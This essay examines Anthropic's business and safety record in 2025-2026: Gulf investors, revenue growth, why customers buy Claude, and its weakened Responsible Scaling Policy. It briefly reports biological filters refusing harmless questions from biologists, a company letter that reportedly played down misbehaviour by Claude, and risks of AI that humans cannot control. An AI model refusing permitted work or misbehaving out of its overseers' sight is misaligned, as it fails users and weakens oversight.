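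However, the founders received their special share only just before the listing, and the Gulf funds made most of their investments while Anthropic was still private. The trust already existed, but large investors in private companies often negotiate extra rights, such as access to internal accounts or a veto over certain decisions. Information alone could be valuable to MGX, which also owns parts of OpenAI and xAI. MGX has invested in SpaceX too, so it profits both from Anthropic and from a company that rents computing power to Anthropic. These holdings aren't sinister for a fund that wants a stake in the whole industry, but they give MGX commercial interests in Anthropic's affairs beyond the share price.

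When MGX launched, its chairman was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. In *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, Fitzgerald (2026) discusses the listing alongside a visit by an Emirati delegation seeking closer ties with American companies. A government can invest for the return and still hope that the investment gives it access.

Amodei himself identified the main danger when he told his staff that investors who might join the next round have some "soft power", because the hope of their money makes it harder to refuse them. The more money the company would lose by refusing, the harder it becomes. An investor who supplies half of a round when nobody else has the money can ask for much more than one who supplies a tenth while others wait to take his place.

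By that measure Anthropic's position improved after the memo. MGX was one of several co-leaders in February 2026, and in November the company turned away most of the orders for its shares. A listed company can also sell new shares to anyone, without having to win over a particular fund. But the $895 billion of commitments weaken Anthropic's position. If sales disappoint while those payments fall due, it will have to raise tens of billions of dollars quickly from nervous investors, and the Gulf's state funds are among the few that could provide that much. Anthropic has so far kept to the limit Amodei set in 2025, but only in good times, when it could easily raise money elsewhere.

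*The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay Dario Amodei published in January 2026, gives one small sign of how his views developed. He warned that the governments of undemocratic countries, other than China, that host large data centres could seize the machines and use the AI for their own ends. He considered this a lesser risk, since those countries don't develop frontier models themselves. QIA was already a shareholder by then, and MGX was about to help lead the next funding round. That he published the warning anyway is evidence of his independence, though it was milder than one might expect from a company that had lobbied to keep such data centres out of the region.

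The milder tone may be his honest judgement. China is well ahead of the Gulf states in AI, and he had always worried more about China. Investors can also affect what a company writes without asking for anything. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety because Anthropic wants to sound like a normal business. Nolan notes, however, that Anthropic did warn buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

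虎嗅网's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026), a Chinese profile of the founders, reports that at the listing ceremony Amodei read out a statement that the company would not bow to commercial or political pressure. Outsiders would soon notice if Anthropic broke its word by building a data centre in Abu Dhabi, but it would be much harder for them to tell if Amodei had decided not to publish a criticism of the UAE.

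## Anthropic's sales to businesses

Investors outside the Gulf were eager to fund Anthropic largely because its sales were growing fast. The company was not yet publishing accounts in July 2025, so Schumpeter relied mainly on what Anthropic and its chief executive chose to disclose. Outsiders first got detailed figures from the registration statement of October 2026 and its amendments, and the column's claims about revenue are largely consistent with them.

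### Where the column's figures came from

Schumpeter reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew roughly tenfold in 2024, to $1 billion. Amodei said it was "substantially beyond" $4 billion by July 2025 and suggested that the company might be "on pace for another 10x" that year, though he didn't want to be held to it. Schumpeter also reports, without giving a source, that businesses supplied 80% of revenue and that Claude 4, then the newest model, was popular with coding start-ups such as Cursor. The claim that Anthropic led in selling models through APIs rests on the company's own data.

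Big Technology gives more exact figures than Amodei did, putting the run rate at $1.4 billion in March 2025, $3 billion in May and nearly $4.5 billion in July. Anthropic's accounts support these figures. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 averaged $461 million a month, or $5.5 billion a year, about what one would expect if the run rate started the quarter near $4.5 billion and kept growing.

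The column's 80% is harder to check because Anthropic now divides its revenue differently. According to Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies, usage fees made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions the other 21%. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) counts usage fees as sales to businesses, which is only roughly right because a self-employed programmer can pay by use and a bank can buy subscriptions for its staff. Still, the 80% looks sound, and the mix seems to have changed little while total revenue grew more than tenfold.

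### Ninefold instead of tenfold

Another tenfold year would have taken the run rate from $1 billion to $10 billion by the end of December 2025. At a steady monthly growth rate *r*, that requires (1 + *r*)<sup>12</sup> = 10, so *r* is about 21%. On this path the run rate would have been $3.6 billion when the column appeared. Anthropic was ahead of that, so it needed to grow only about 16% a month for the rest of the year. It grew about 14% a month, and Sacra puts the run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, slightly below Amodei's forecast.

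Anthropic's actual revenue in 2025 was $4.585 billion, about half its final run rate, and $2.04 billion of it came in the last quarter. The run rate doubled between July and December, but comparing July's run rate of $4.5 billion with revenue for the whole year could wrongly suggest that sales had stalled.

Quarterly revenue avoids most of these problems. The table draws on Rijo, Sacra and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*. The figures for the first and last quarters of 2025 are revenue totals for longer periods minus revenue for the known quarters.

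| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Revenue times four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | – | $1.5 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% | $3.1 billion |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | $5.5 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | $8.2 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | $18.9 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $46.2 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | $67.8 billion |

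Anthropic's growth slowed throughout 2025, but its revenue then more than doubled twice in a row, far exceeding what the 2025 trend implied. Sacra estimates that the run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October 2026, almost nine times its level ten months earlier. In July 2025, Amodei told The Economist that he didn't think the company's growth had a precedent "in the history of capitalism". The growth since then has made that claim more believable.

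### Who led in API sales?

A survey published a few days after the column supported the claim about APIs. For the *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025), the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures questioned more than 150 technical leaders at start-ups and large companies. The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, which carries Menlo's announcement, gives Anthropic 32% of business use and OpenAI 25%, down from 50% in 2023. heise online's *Changing of the guard* gives Google 20%, Meta 9% and DeepSeek 1%. In coding, Anthropic led OpenAI by 42% to 21%.

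Menlo is hardly neutral, since it is a major investor in Anthropic that led one of its funding rounds and joined the $3.5 billion round of March 2025 (Gülen, 2025). The sample is also small. If each of 150 people counts once, the standard error of the gap between the two companies is √((0.32 + 0.25 − 0.07²)/150), or about six percentage points. Anthropic's overall lead of seven points could therefore easily have been luck, but its 21-point lead in coding is too large for that, provided that most of the respondents answered the coding question.

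The choice of people to ask may also have biased the results, and a larger sample wouldn't correct that. A firm that invests in start-ups may have asked too many of them because it knows a lot of them, and young software companies were among Claude's keenest customers.

A later survey by a16z, Marc Andreessen's venture firm and an investor in OpenAI, found OpenAI well ahead, with about 56% of companies' spending on models. Each venture firm's survey therefore put a company it had invested in first. The a16z survey also found that Anthropic was gaining, and that 44% of the companies used its models in production, not just in tests. a16z also cites the data firm Yipit's panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic.

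Both findings could be right, because the surveys measured different things. Yipit counts a company as a customer of every supplier it uses, whether through an API or a finished application. An insurer that gives ChatGPT to all its employees but builds its claims software on Claude would count for both suppliers in Yipit's panel, but for only Anthropic in a survey about software built on models. The column claimed a lead only in APIs, where Anthropic was strongest.

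The revenue figures offer some support for that claim. Menlo estimated that companies' annual spending on models had reached $8.4 billion. If 80% of Anthropic's $4.5 billion run rate came from businesses, that was $3.6 billion, or 43% of Menlo's total. Part of the $3.6 billion was for subscriptions, so an API share of about a third is believable. Schumpeter was right to write only that the data "suggest" a lead, though an explanation of how Anthropic had calculated it would have helped readers.

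### How Anthropic passed OpenAI

In July 2025 OpenAI was the bigger company overall. Its annual revenue run rate had reached $10 billion in June, more than twice Anthropic's. A year later the order had reversed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $10 billion, a figure from an anonymous source, and Anthropic's as $17 billion.

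Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's in the spring of 2026, judging by the growth rates in 孙 (2026), *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, a Chinese report on the same results. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was 2.6 times that of a year earlier, so it took in about $3.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as Anthropic. OpenAI's revenue grew by 17% in the second quarter of 2026 and by nearly 50% in the third, which implies about $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second. Anthropic's revenue in those quarters was $4.7 billion and $11.6 billion.

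These figures exaggerate Anthropic's lead, because the two companies count sales through partners differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models to their own cloud customers and keep part of the price. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, about 20% according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

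Both methods comply with American accounting rules, under which the correct method depends on who is selling to the customer. Anthropic considers itself the seller and the cloud companies its sales channels. OpenAI considers Microsoft the seller when a customer buys through Microsoft's cloud. The choice can greatly change reported revenue, but it doesn't change either company's profit, since Anthropic later subtracts the cloud provider's cut as an expense.

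OpenAI's own investors found this confusing. In September 2026 news outlets reported that its run rate was $70 billion, and in October the figure turned out to be $50 billion. Mills explains that the higher number was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted a fair comparison. OpenAI's sales had not fallen, though some commentators took the correction as a sign of trouble. If OpenAI keeps 20 cents of each dollar of partners' sales, the $20 billion gap means that partners were selling about $25 billion of its services a year.

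Raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue in the same proportion brings it to about $14 billion and reduces Anthropic's lead from 70% to roughly 20%. The date when Anthropic moved ahead stays the same, because OpenAI's second-quarter revenue would rise only to about $9.3 billion. The adjusted comparison better measures how much customers spend on each company's models.

The same adjustment matters for sales to businesses, where OpenAI is catching up. 孙 reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said its business revenue had doubled in a single quarter while consumer revenue rose by 20%, and that each now supplied about half the total. OpenAI's business revenue was therefore about $5 billion, or perhaps $9 billion by Anthropic's method if all the partner sales are to businesses. Anthropic's revenue from customers who pay by use was about $13 billion in the same quarter. Anthropic was still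 well ahead in business sales, for which the column praised it, but OpenAI could close the gap quickly if it kept growing at that rate.

### What coding did for the company

Programmers were the main reason for Anthropic's rise. Menlo dates that rise to June 2024, when the company released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which programmers liked. Cursor, an editor in which an AI model writes and changes code, paid to use Claude through the API, so Anthropic earned more whenever Cursor's users gave Claude more work. Schumpeter reports that Anthropic saw programmers as early adopters who would introduce Claude to the rest of their companies.

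Anthropic began selling its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, two months before OpenAI's first comparable product. Anthropic had built the tool for its own staff and, according to Schumpeter, sold it only as an afterthought. This fits Amodei's recollection in Fortune of the company's beginnings: "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money."

Claude Code is an agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps instead of answering one question. When a programmer asks it to fix a bug, it reads the relevant files, changes some of them, runs the program's tests, reads the error messages and tries again, until it has a set of changes for the programmer to review. Each step is a separate exchange with the model, and Anthropic charges for both the text sent to the model and the text it produces. The price is set per token, which is about three-quarters of an English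 word.

Anthropic's revenue can rise much faster than its number of users because agents use far more tokens than short questions do. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens sent to the model and $20 per million tokens it writes, so a question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs 1.4 cents. If an agent needs 50 steps to fix a fault, and in each step sends 40,000 tokens of code and earlier results and receives 1,000, the customer pays $8 for the two million tokens sent and $1 for the 50,000 received. The $9 total is more than 600 times the price of the question, though the real bill would be lower because Anthropic gives discounts for text that the agent sends repeatedly.

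The accounts fit that explanation. Anthropic reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Total revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times what it was a year earlier. If the two figures cover similar periods, those earlier customers account for roughly three-quarters of today's revenue.

It is less clear how much of this is due to Claude Code itself. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls it the biggest catalyst of the company's growth and says its run rate passed $2.5 billion in February 2026. That is about $210 million a month, or about an eighth of the company's average monthly revenue of nearly $1.6 billion at the time. But other companies also run their coding tools on Claude, and their payments appear as ordinary API sales. PitchBook, a financial data firm,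 puts Claude Code's share of the market for coding tools in businesses at 54%. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* describes people with no knowledge of programming using Claude Code to build apps.

### Customers who can leave

PitchBook notes that dependence on coding is also a risk, because revenue would suffer if demand for coding tools levelled off or split among specialised products. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although none supplied more than 10%. Their share seems to be falling, from an implied 29% or so in the first half of the year to 21% in the third quarter. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them had spent over $10 million.

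A more serious weakness is that many contracts, according to Herrera and Kahn, let customers reduce or stop their use with little or no notice. Schumpeter calls the run rate "recurring" revenue, a term that usually suggests subscriptions or long contracts, but customers who pay by use may not return the next month. At the end of September Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than eleven weeks' sales at the third quarter's pace. It has begun to offer lower prices to companies that commit to a minimum payment over several years, but its own commitments to suppliers of computing power are far larger and last much longer.

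Opinions differ on how readily customers will switch. PitchBook thinks Claude Code is hard to remove once a company has built it into the systems that test and release its software. Sacra notes that many companies buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out. Both may be right, but about different customers. A business that calls Claude through an API can often switch models with modest effort, while one that has trained hundreds of programmers to use Claude Code would lose more by switching.

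The column's example of this danger is Cursor, one of Anthropic's best-known customers. Anthropic began competing with Cursor when it started selling Claude Code, which gave Cursor a strong reason to depend on it less. Cursor now offers Composer 2.5, a model it built on an open-weights model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a product for lawyers, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Anthropic probably gains more from selling its own tools than it loses this way, but every market it enters gives some customers a reason to look for alternatives.

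The cloud companies are in a similar position. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic and also resell its models. Google, at least, competes with Anthropic directly by offering its own Gemini models to the same customers on the same platform.

Anthropic also has customers it ought to lose. It estimates that people and companies breaking its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these breaches may be harmless, but Anthropic sells itself as the careful supplier, and it gives up revenue each time it enforces its rules.

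### The slowdown of 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. Almost any other business would be delighted with that, and it disappointed people only because revenue had grown by 144% in the quarter before. Anthropic had grown at nearly the same pace at the end of 2025, just before its two fastest quarters, so one slow quarter is weak evidence that the boom is ending. But it was also the first quarter in the table in which the company added less revenue than in the quarter before ($5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion).

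Mowshowitz mainly blames the models for the slowdown. He writes that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus released in 2026, that Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data made its Fable model less attractive, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If he is right about the models, some buyers have little loyalty, since they reacted within months.

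Price had a smaller effect. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue. Without them, and with the same use, growth would have been about 52%, still far below 144%. However, OpenAI has been cutting prices aggressively. At the end of September it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which, by OpenAI's own measurements, matched Astra on a test of difficult programming tasks at about a fifth of the cost per task. Anthropic may have to cut its prices further, and its revenue would then fall unless customers used much more of its AI.

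Anthropic would also need enough computing power to serve these customers. In the third quarter, it spent just over half of its computing and infrastructure budget on expensive short-term rentals. Revenue per dollar of total computing and infrastructure spending fell to $1.72, from $2.08 in the second quarter. If Anthropic limits usage to avoid paying such high prices, customers can try a competitor the same day.

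Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the last quarter of the year. Sacra estimates that the run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, or by 23% in three months, which was not an encouraging first sign. Even so, Anthropic would need to add only another $10 billion to its run rate by the end of December to achieve the tenfold growth in a year that Amodei hoped for in 2025.

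## Whether the safety mission wins customers and changes rivals

Anthropic's sales grew almost as fast as Amodei hoped, but that doesn't explain why customers signed. Schumpeter believes the company's caution is part of the reason. Amodei also claims that this caution makes rival developers more careful. His claim would be easier to believe if Schumpeter were right, because rivals would then have a commercial reason to offer safety. Otherwise, Anthropic could influence them only by example or through the law.

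### From scruples to sales

According to Schumpeter, Anthropic decided early on that it could not in good conscience make entertainment or leisure products, because people might become addicted to them, so it made AI for work instead. Businesses turned out to want reliable models and research into why models go wrong, much as Anthropic's researchers did. Amodei calls this focus on work "synergistic" with the safety mission.

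Amodei gave Fortune an economic version of the argument about addiction. Consumer companies tend to end up relying on advertising, so they earn more when people spend longer in the app, which leads them towards products like "AI girlfriends". He didn't object to such products in principle, but he wasn't sure "the incentives point toward the good way". His argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to sell to businesses. ChatGPT was already famous when Claude came out, and a small latecomer would have struggled to win consumers from it. Amodei also recalls that the founders had no idea how they would make money, so the explanation that ethics led them to business customers is probably partly hindsight.

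What businesses want is harder to judge, because "safety" covers several things. An insurer wants a model that follows instructions, doesn't invent facts and doesn't reveal customers' records. Anthropic wants this too, but it also wants to stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons, and to keep future models under human control. Work on the last two aims benefits the insurer's competitors as much as the insurer, even if they buy from OpenAI, so the insurer has little reason to pay extra for it.

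Some of Anthropic's research serves both its safety mission and its customers. Anthropic trains Claude with a method it calls constitutional AI, which starts from a written list of principles. The model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using these principles, then learns from the improved versions. Another model compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and the results guide further training. A model that has learned to follow a rule against helping with weapons may also be better at following a bank's rule against giving investment advice. Anthropic also uses "constitutional classifiers", separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers for attempts to get round the rules.

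The commercial case for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is more speculative. None of the customers in Fortune's profile of Anthropic mentions it as a reason for choosing Claude. Still, an engineer who knew why a model had made a mistake could fix the cause instead of guessing, which would surely appeal to a customer such as a bank.

Reliability itself is worth money, especially for agents. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to complete a task and gets each step right 99% of the time. It will finish 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%, of its tasks without a mistake. If it gets each step right 99.5% of the time, it will finish about 78%. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so both figures are too low, but a small advantage at each step still becomes a large one over a long task.

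This makes Schumpeter's explanation hard to distinguish from the main alternative, that companies buy Claude because it writes the best code. A programmer who calls Claude the best at coding may mean only that it makes fewer mistakes.

### What buyers give as their reasons

If companies choose Claude for its safety, Anthropic should do best with cautious customers such as banks and hospitals, and they should stay when a competitor releases a slightly more capable model. If companies choose Claude because it writes good code, Anthropic should do best with programmers, and customers should use other models for other work and leave when a competitor's model writes better code.

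Most of the evidence suggests that customers choose Anthropic for its coding ability rather than its safety mission. In Menlo's 2025 survey, Anthropic led OpenAI by 21 points in coding but by only seven overall. The slowdown of 2026 also supports this explanation, if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's models were the main cause.

The interviews in Fortune's profile mostly suggest the same. Figma, which makes design software, had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models. David Kossnick, Figma's head of AI products, said the company chose Claude for a tool that turns a typed description into a working app because Claude's code was "consistently impressive". Figma still uses OpenAI and Google for other features. Rob Thomas, IBM's chief commercial officer, liked how Claude handled old programming languages such as COBOL, which still runs on the mainframes of banks and insurers.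 But he thought a product built only on Claude would probably be too expensive.

Other buyers praised Claude for different work. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, evaluated many models for clinical-trial paperwork, and says its system built around Claude cut the time to compile a report from at least 12 weeks to about 10 minutes. Microsoft had used only OpenAI's models in its office software, but switched some tasks to Claude because it was better with spreadsheets and presentations. These examples suggest that Claude appeals to more than programmers, but they aren't evidence that safety wins customers, since both companies chose Claude for how well it did the job.

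The best evidence that safety wins customers comes from Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers. Nick Johnston, who leads its technology partnerships, said clients, particularly in finance and health care, had pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure. Anthropic should do well in these industries if safety attracts customers. Fortune reported that independent safety tests at the time supported the clients' impression. But Johnston's account is second-hand, and his job is to promote partnerships like this one.

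Regulated companies don't always talk about safety. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, mentions the insurer AIG, which says Claude made some of its underwriting eight to ten times faster during a pilot. In Dubach's view, contracts in regulated industries came down to a "bake-off", in which the buyer tries several products and picks a winner. AIG's claim is only weak evidence that it didn't care about safety, because a company that wants to impress its shareholders will talk about the hours it saved rather than the lawsuits it avoided.

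A bank may well treat safety as a minimum requirement, rejecting every model that fails its security review and buying the most capable of the rest. Safety would then matter greatly to the bank but give Anthropic no advantage unless OpenAI's and Google's models failed the review. This fits what both Salesforce and Figma reported. It would also explain why a buyer who insists on safety might still name performance as the reason for choosing Claude. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* names "costs and trust" as measures that matter to companies, and trust could matter to them as a minimum requirement.

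Interviews with a handful of companies chosen by a journalist can't settle whether safety wins customers. Market-share surveys have larger samples, but they only record which models companies use, not why. A better survey would ask buyers whether any model had failed their security review and how much capability they would give up for a safer one.

One survey casts doubt on the idea that businesses insist on reliability in every sense. The technology analyst Nick Patience cites research by Futurum in November 2026, which found that usage limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked work at 62% of companies using Claude in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Part of the gap may be because companies that use Claude for coding make heavier demands on it, but a supplier that wins on dependability would not usually have the worst record of interruptions.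 Claude's two most advanced models had also gone offline for nearly three weeks that summer because of a dispute with the government, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Customers kept buying despite these interruptions.

### The people who say that safety sells

Nearly everyone who says plainly that safety wins customers would profit if others believed it. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Mhatre's firm owns part of it. They would probably make the claim whether or not it was true, so their claim is very little evidence either way.

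It also matters what they count as safety. Kate Jensen, until recently Anthropic's head of sales, told Fortune that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, and summed up their test as "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" That is a test of product quality. If safety means only this, it sells for the same reason any other kind of quality does, and a developer with no interest in preventing catastrophes could supply it just as well.

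Baillie Gifford, a Scottish investment firm, bought shares in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round before publishing *Anthropic: why we are backing the AI frontrunner* (2025). The firm praises Claude's reliability and interpretability as features that businesses with sensitive data need. The small print classes the article as advertising under Swiss law. The developments that the firm says persuaded it to invest were commercial: better profit margins, the success of Claude Code and strength with business customers.

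### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Amodei told Schumpeter that other companies feel compelled to follow Anthropic's example. His argument for a race to the top doesn't require customers to pay for safety. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023, is the obvious place to look for evidence that rivals have followed.

The policy was modeled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which are stricter for deadlier organisms. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels by what they could do. It would test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone who wanted to make a biological weapon. If a model crossed the threshold for the next level, the policy required that level's safeguards, including better protection against theft of the model and better filters against misuse. Until these were ready, Anthropic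 would not release the model and, if necessary, would pause training. Anthropic first applied the third level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both link tests for dangerous abilities to safeguards in a similar way. The timing is what one would expect if the two companies were copying Anthropic.

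Dubach points out that similar regulatory pressure could have produced the same result. The dates partly support his explanation. In July 2023, before Anthropic published its framework, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from the leading developers. The British government then asked them to set out their safety policies before its AI summit that November. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, and Google DeepMind had published its own only days earlier. METR, an independent evaluator, had also helped develop the idea and recommended it to the whole industry.

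Government pressure is a good explanation for why the companies published something, but a weaker one for why they chose thresholds tied to safeguards. Anthropic's example probably influenced that choice. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long attack on the company by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. This concession is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own claim because a critic has no reason to flatter the company, but it is still one person's judgement.

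Dubach proposes testing the race to the top by comparing how fast safety practices spread with how fast capabilities do. He thinks the evidence up to May 2026 showed capabilities spreading faster. The two speeds are hard to compare, because a rival can publish a framework after a few weeks of writing but may need years and billions of dollars to match a model. A clearer test would be whether a rival copied a costly practice that Anthropic had adopted before any government asked for it. In 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, and OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6. But Lawfare reported in October that OpenAI had done so at the government's request. Mythos may have helped alarm the officials who made the request, in which case Anthropic influenced OpenAI only indirectly.

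Anthropic's influence on its rivals will now be harder to judge. California's SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, so publishing one is no longer evidence that a rival followed Anthropic's example.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In early 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer commits the company to stopping on its own. Dubach cites a Time report that the company had dropped its main safety pledge in favour of a non-binding framework, which Anthropic said "can and will change". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about the risks.

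A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic stops while everyone else continues, the most capable models will soon come from developers that Anthropic considers less careful, and Anthropic will lose the influence that justified building frontier models. Mowshowitz reprints Amodei's later reply to Calvin and summarises Amodei's defence as a need for flexibility.

But the pledge to stop was valuable only because it could bind Anthropic when its safeguards were not ready and stopping would mean losing a great deal of money. Anthropic also knew about careless rivals well before 2026. Its founders had left one in 2021, and they made the pledge anyway.

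In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic moved closer to that position a year later, when it gave up its unilateral promise. In this case the less demanding commitment spread, as happens in a race to the bottom rather than a race to the top.

Calvin objects to the "frontier compliance framework", which Anthropic wrote to supplement its Responsible Scaling Policy. He says it is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. This may matter because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under the law. If the weaker document is the one that counts under SB 53, Anthropic can legally depart from the stronger one. Amodei again cites flexibility in his defence, which is unlikely to reassure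 people who wanted binding commitments.

The revised policy still has a threshold for the speed-up that comes from AI doing AI research, and Anthropic announced in its amended filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met that threshold. Five days earlier, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported that the company was developing its models twice as fast as a year before, an estimate METR made with access to internal data. A company that cared only for appearances would not have given an outside evaluator that access. But announcing that the danger has grown falls well short of promising to stop.

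### Calvin's list and Amodei's

Calvin's criticism became prominent in October 2026, after Anthropic's draft bill leaked. On 19 October he complained that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter and listed nine things it had done over the previous year that made him wonder what Anthropic was.

Four of them concern the speed of development. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, and used large amounts of it to speed up its own AI research. Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Two concern the weakened policies. The rest concern what Anthropic told others: the draft bill, a letter to Congress that played down misbehaviour by Claude, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

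Amodei answered in a long post on 21 October. He began with his own list of nine choices that he said had made AI safer and cost the company a lot of money. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei then said that Calvin's items on speed were ordinary business and predated Amodei's appeal to slow down, defended the new policies, and took responsibility for the three statements, which he agreed Anthropic could have handled better.

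Amodei's list is useful because a company that only pretends to be careful will avoid sacrifices that nobody forces on it. By that standard, some of his examples are much better than others. Anthropic backed SB 53, but the law mostly required what the company was already doing. The export controls it supports also hold back Chinese competitors. It publishes long reports on its models and wrote a policy essay, neither of which costs much for a company of its size. The gift of 5% in stock to a public benefit fund is generous but does not make its models safer.

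The biological safeguards are a better example. Amodei wrote that they are so strict that biologists joke about them. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”*, also reports his remark that rivals sometimes cite them as a reason not to buy from Anthropic. A company that refuses a biologist's harmless question loses some of that biologist's business and gains no revenue in return. Anthropic also gives up sales when it turns away companies under Chinese control, and its dispute with the Pentagon did it serious harm.

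This defence is in some tension with what Amodei told Schumpeter and Fortune in 2025. He said then that safety and business support each other, but his answer to Calvin depends on safety being expensive. Both claims can be true, because customers pay for a dependable model and resent a filter that blocks their work. In that case, Schumpeter's argument applies only to the kinds of safety that any sensible software company would want to sell, and the rest of the mission, the part that makes Anthropic unusual, is mostly a cost.

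Amodei's most interesting example is Mythos. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so in April Anthropic gave a preview to a small group of cyber-defence partners to let them repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic made the models generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against misuse. He wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

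By October, according to Constantin, Anthropic thought that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Mythos's lead over that model lasted about eight months, and Anthropic kept Mythos from most customers for half of that time. The sacrifice was real but is hard to see in the accounts, because revenue more than doubled in the second quarter even though most customers couldn't use Mythos until June. Revenue might have grown faster with an earlier release, but Anthropic was also short of computing power and might have struggled to serve everyone who wanted the model. The restriction may even have been good publicity, since a company's reluctance to release a model suggests that the model is powerful.

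Mowshowitz thinks none of the nine choices was a "nefarious" scheme, but that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. He is pleased that Amodei answered at length but still finds the company frustrating. His view is sensible. The nine sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say about risk. But they aren't evidence against Calvin's point about speed, because a sincere company can make sacrifices and still help bring about the danger it fears.

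### Former allies

Other safety advocates have gone further than Calvin. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters for a ban on AI that builds better AI. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed.

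If the danger comes from the first AI that humans can't control, the leading developer is the most likely to build it, however careful it is. Anthropic has more safeguards than most developers, but its strategy requires it to be in the lead or close to it. Its supporters reply that some developer will lead anyway, so it had better be one that worries about the danger.

CA23's criticism depends on the length of that lead. According to CA23, Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can still control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, before continuing. CA23 predicts that the lead will be less than a month, which is very little time for a problem that years of research have not solved. Amodei's estimate for Mythos is longer, at several months, but he also says that Anthropic gave up much of that lead to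 release a single model safely.

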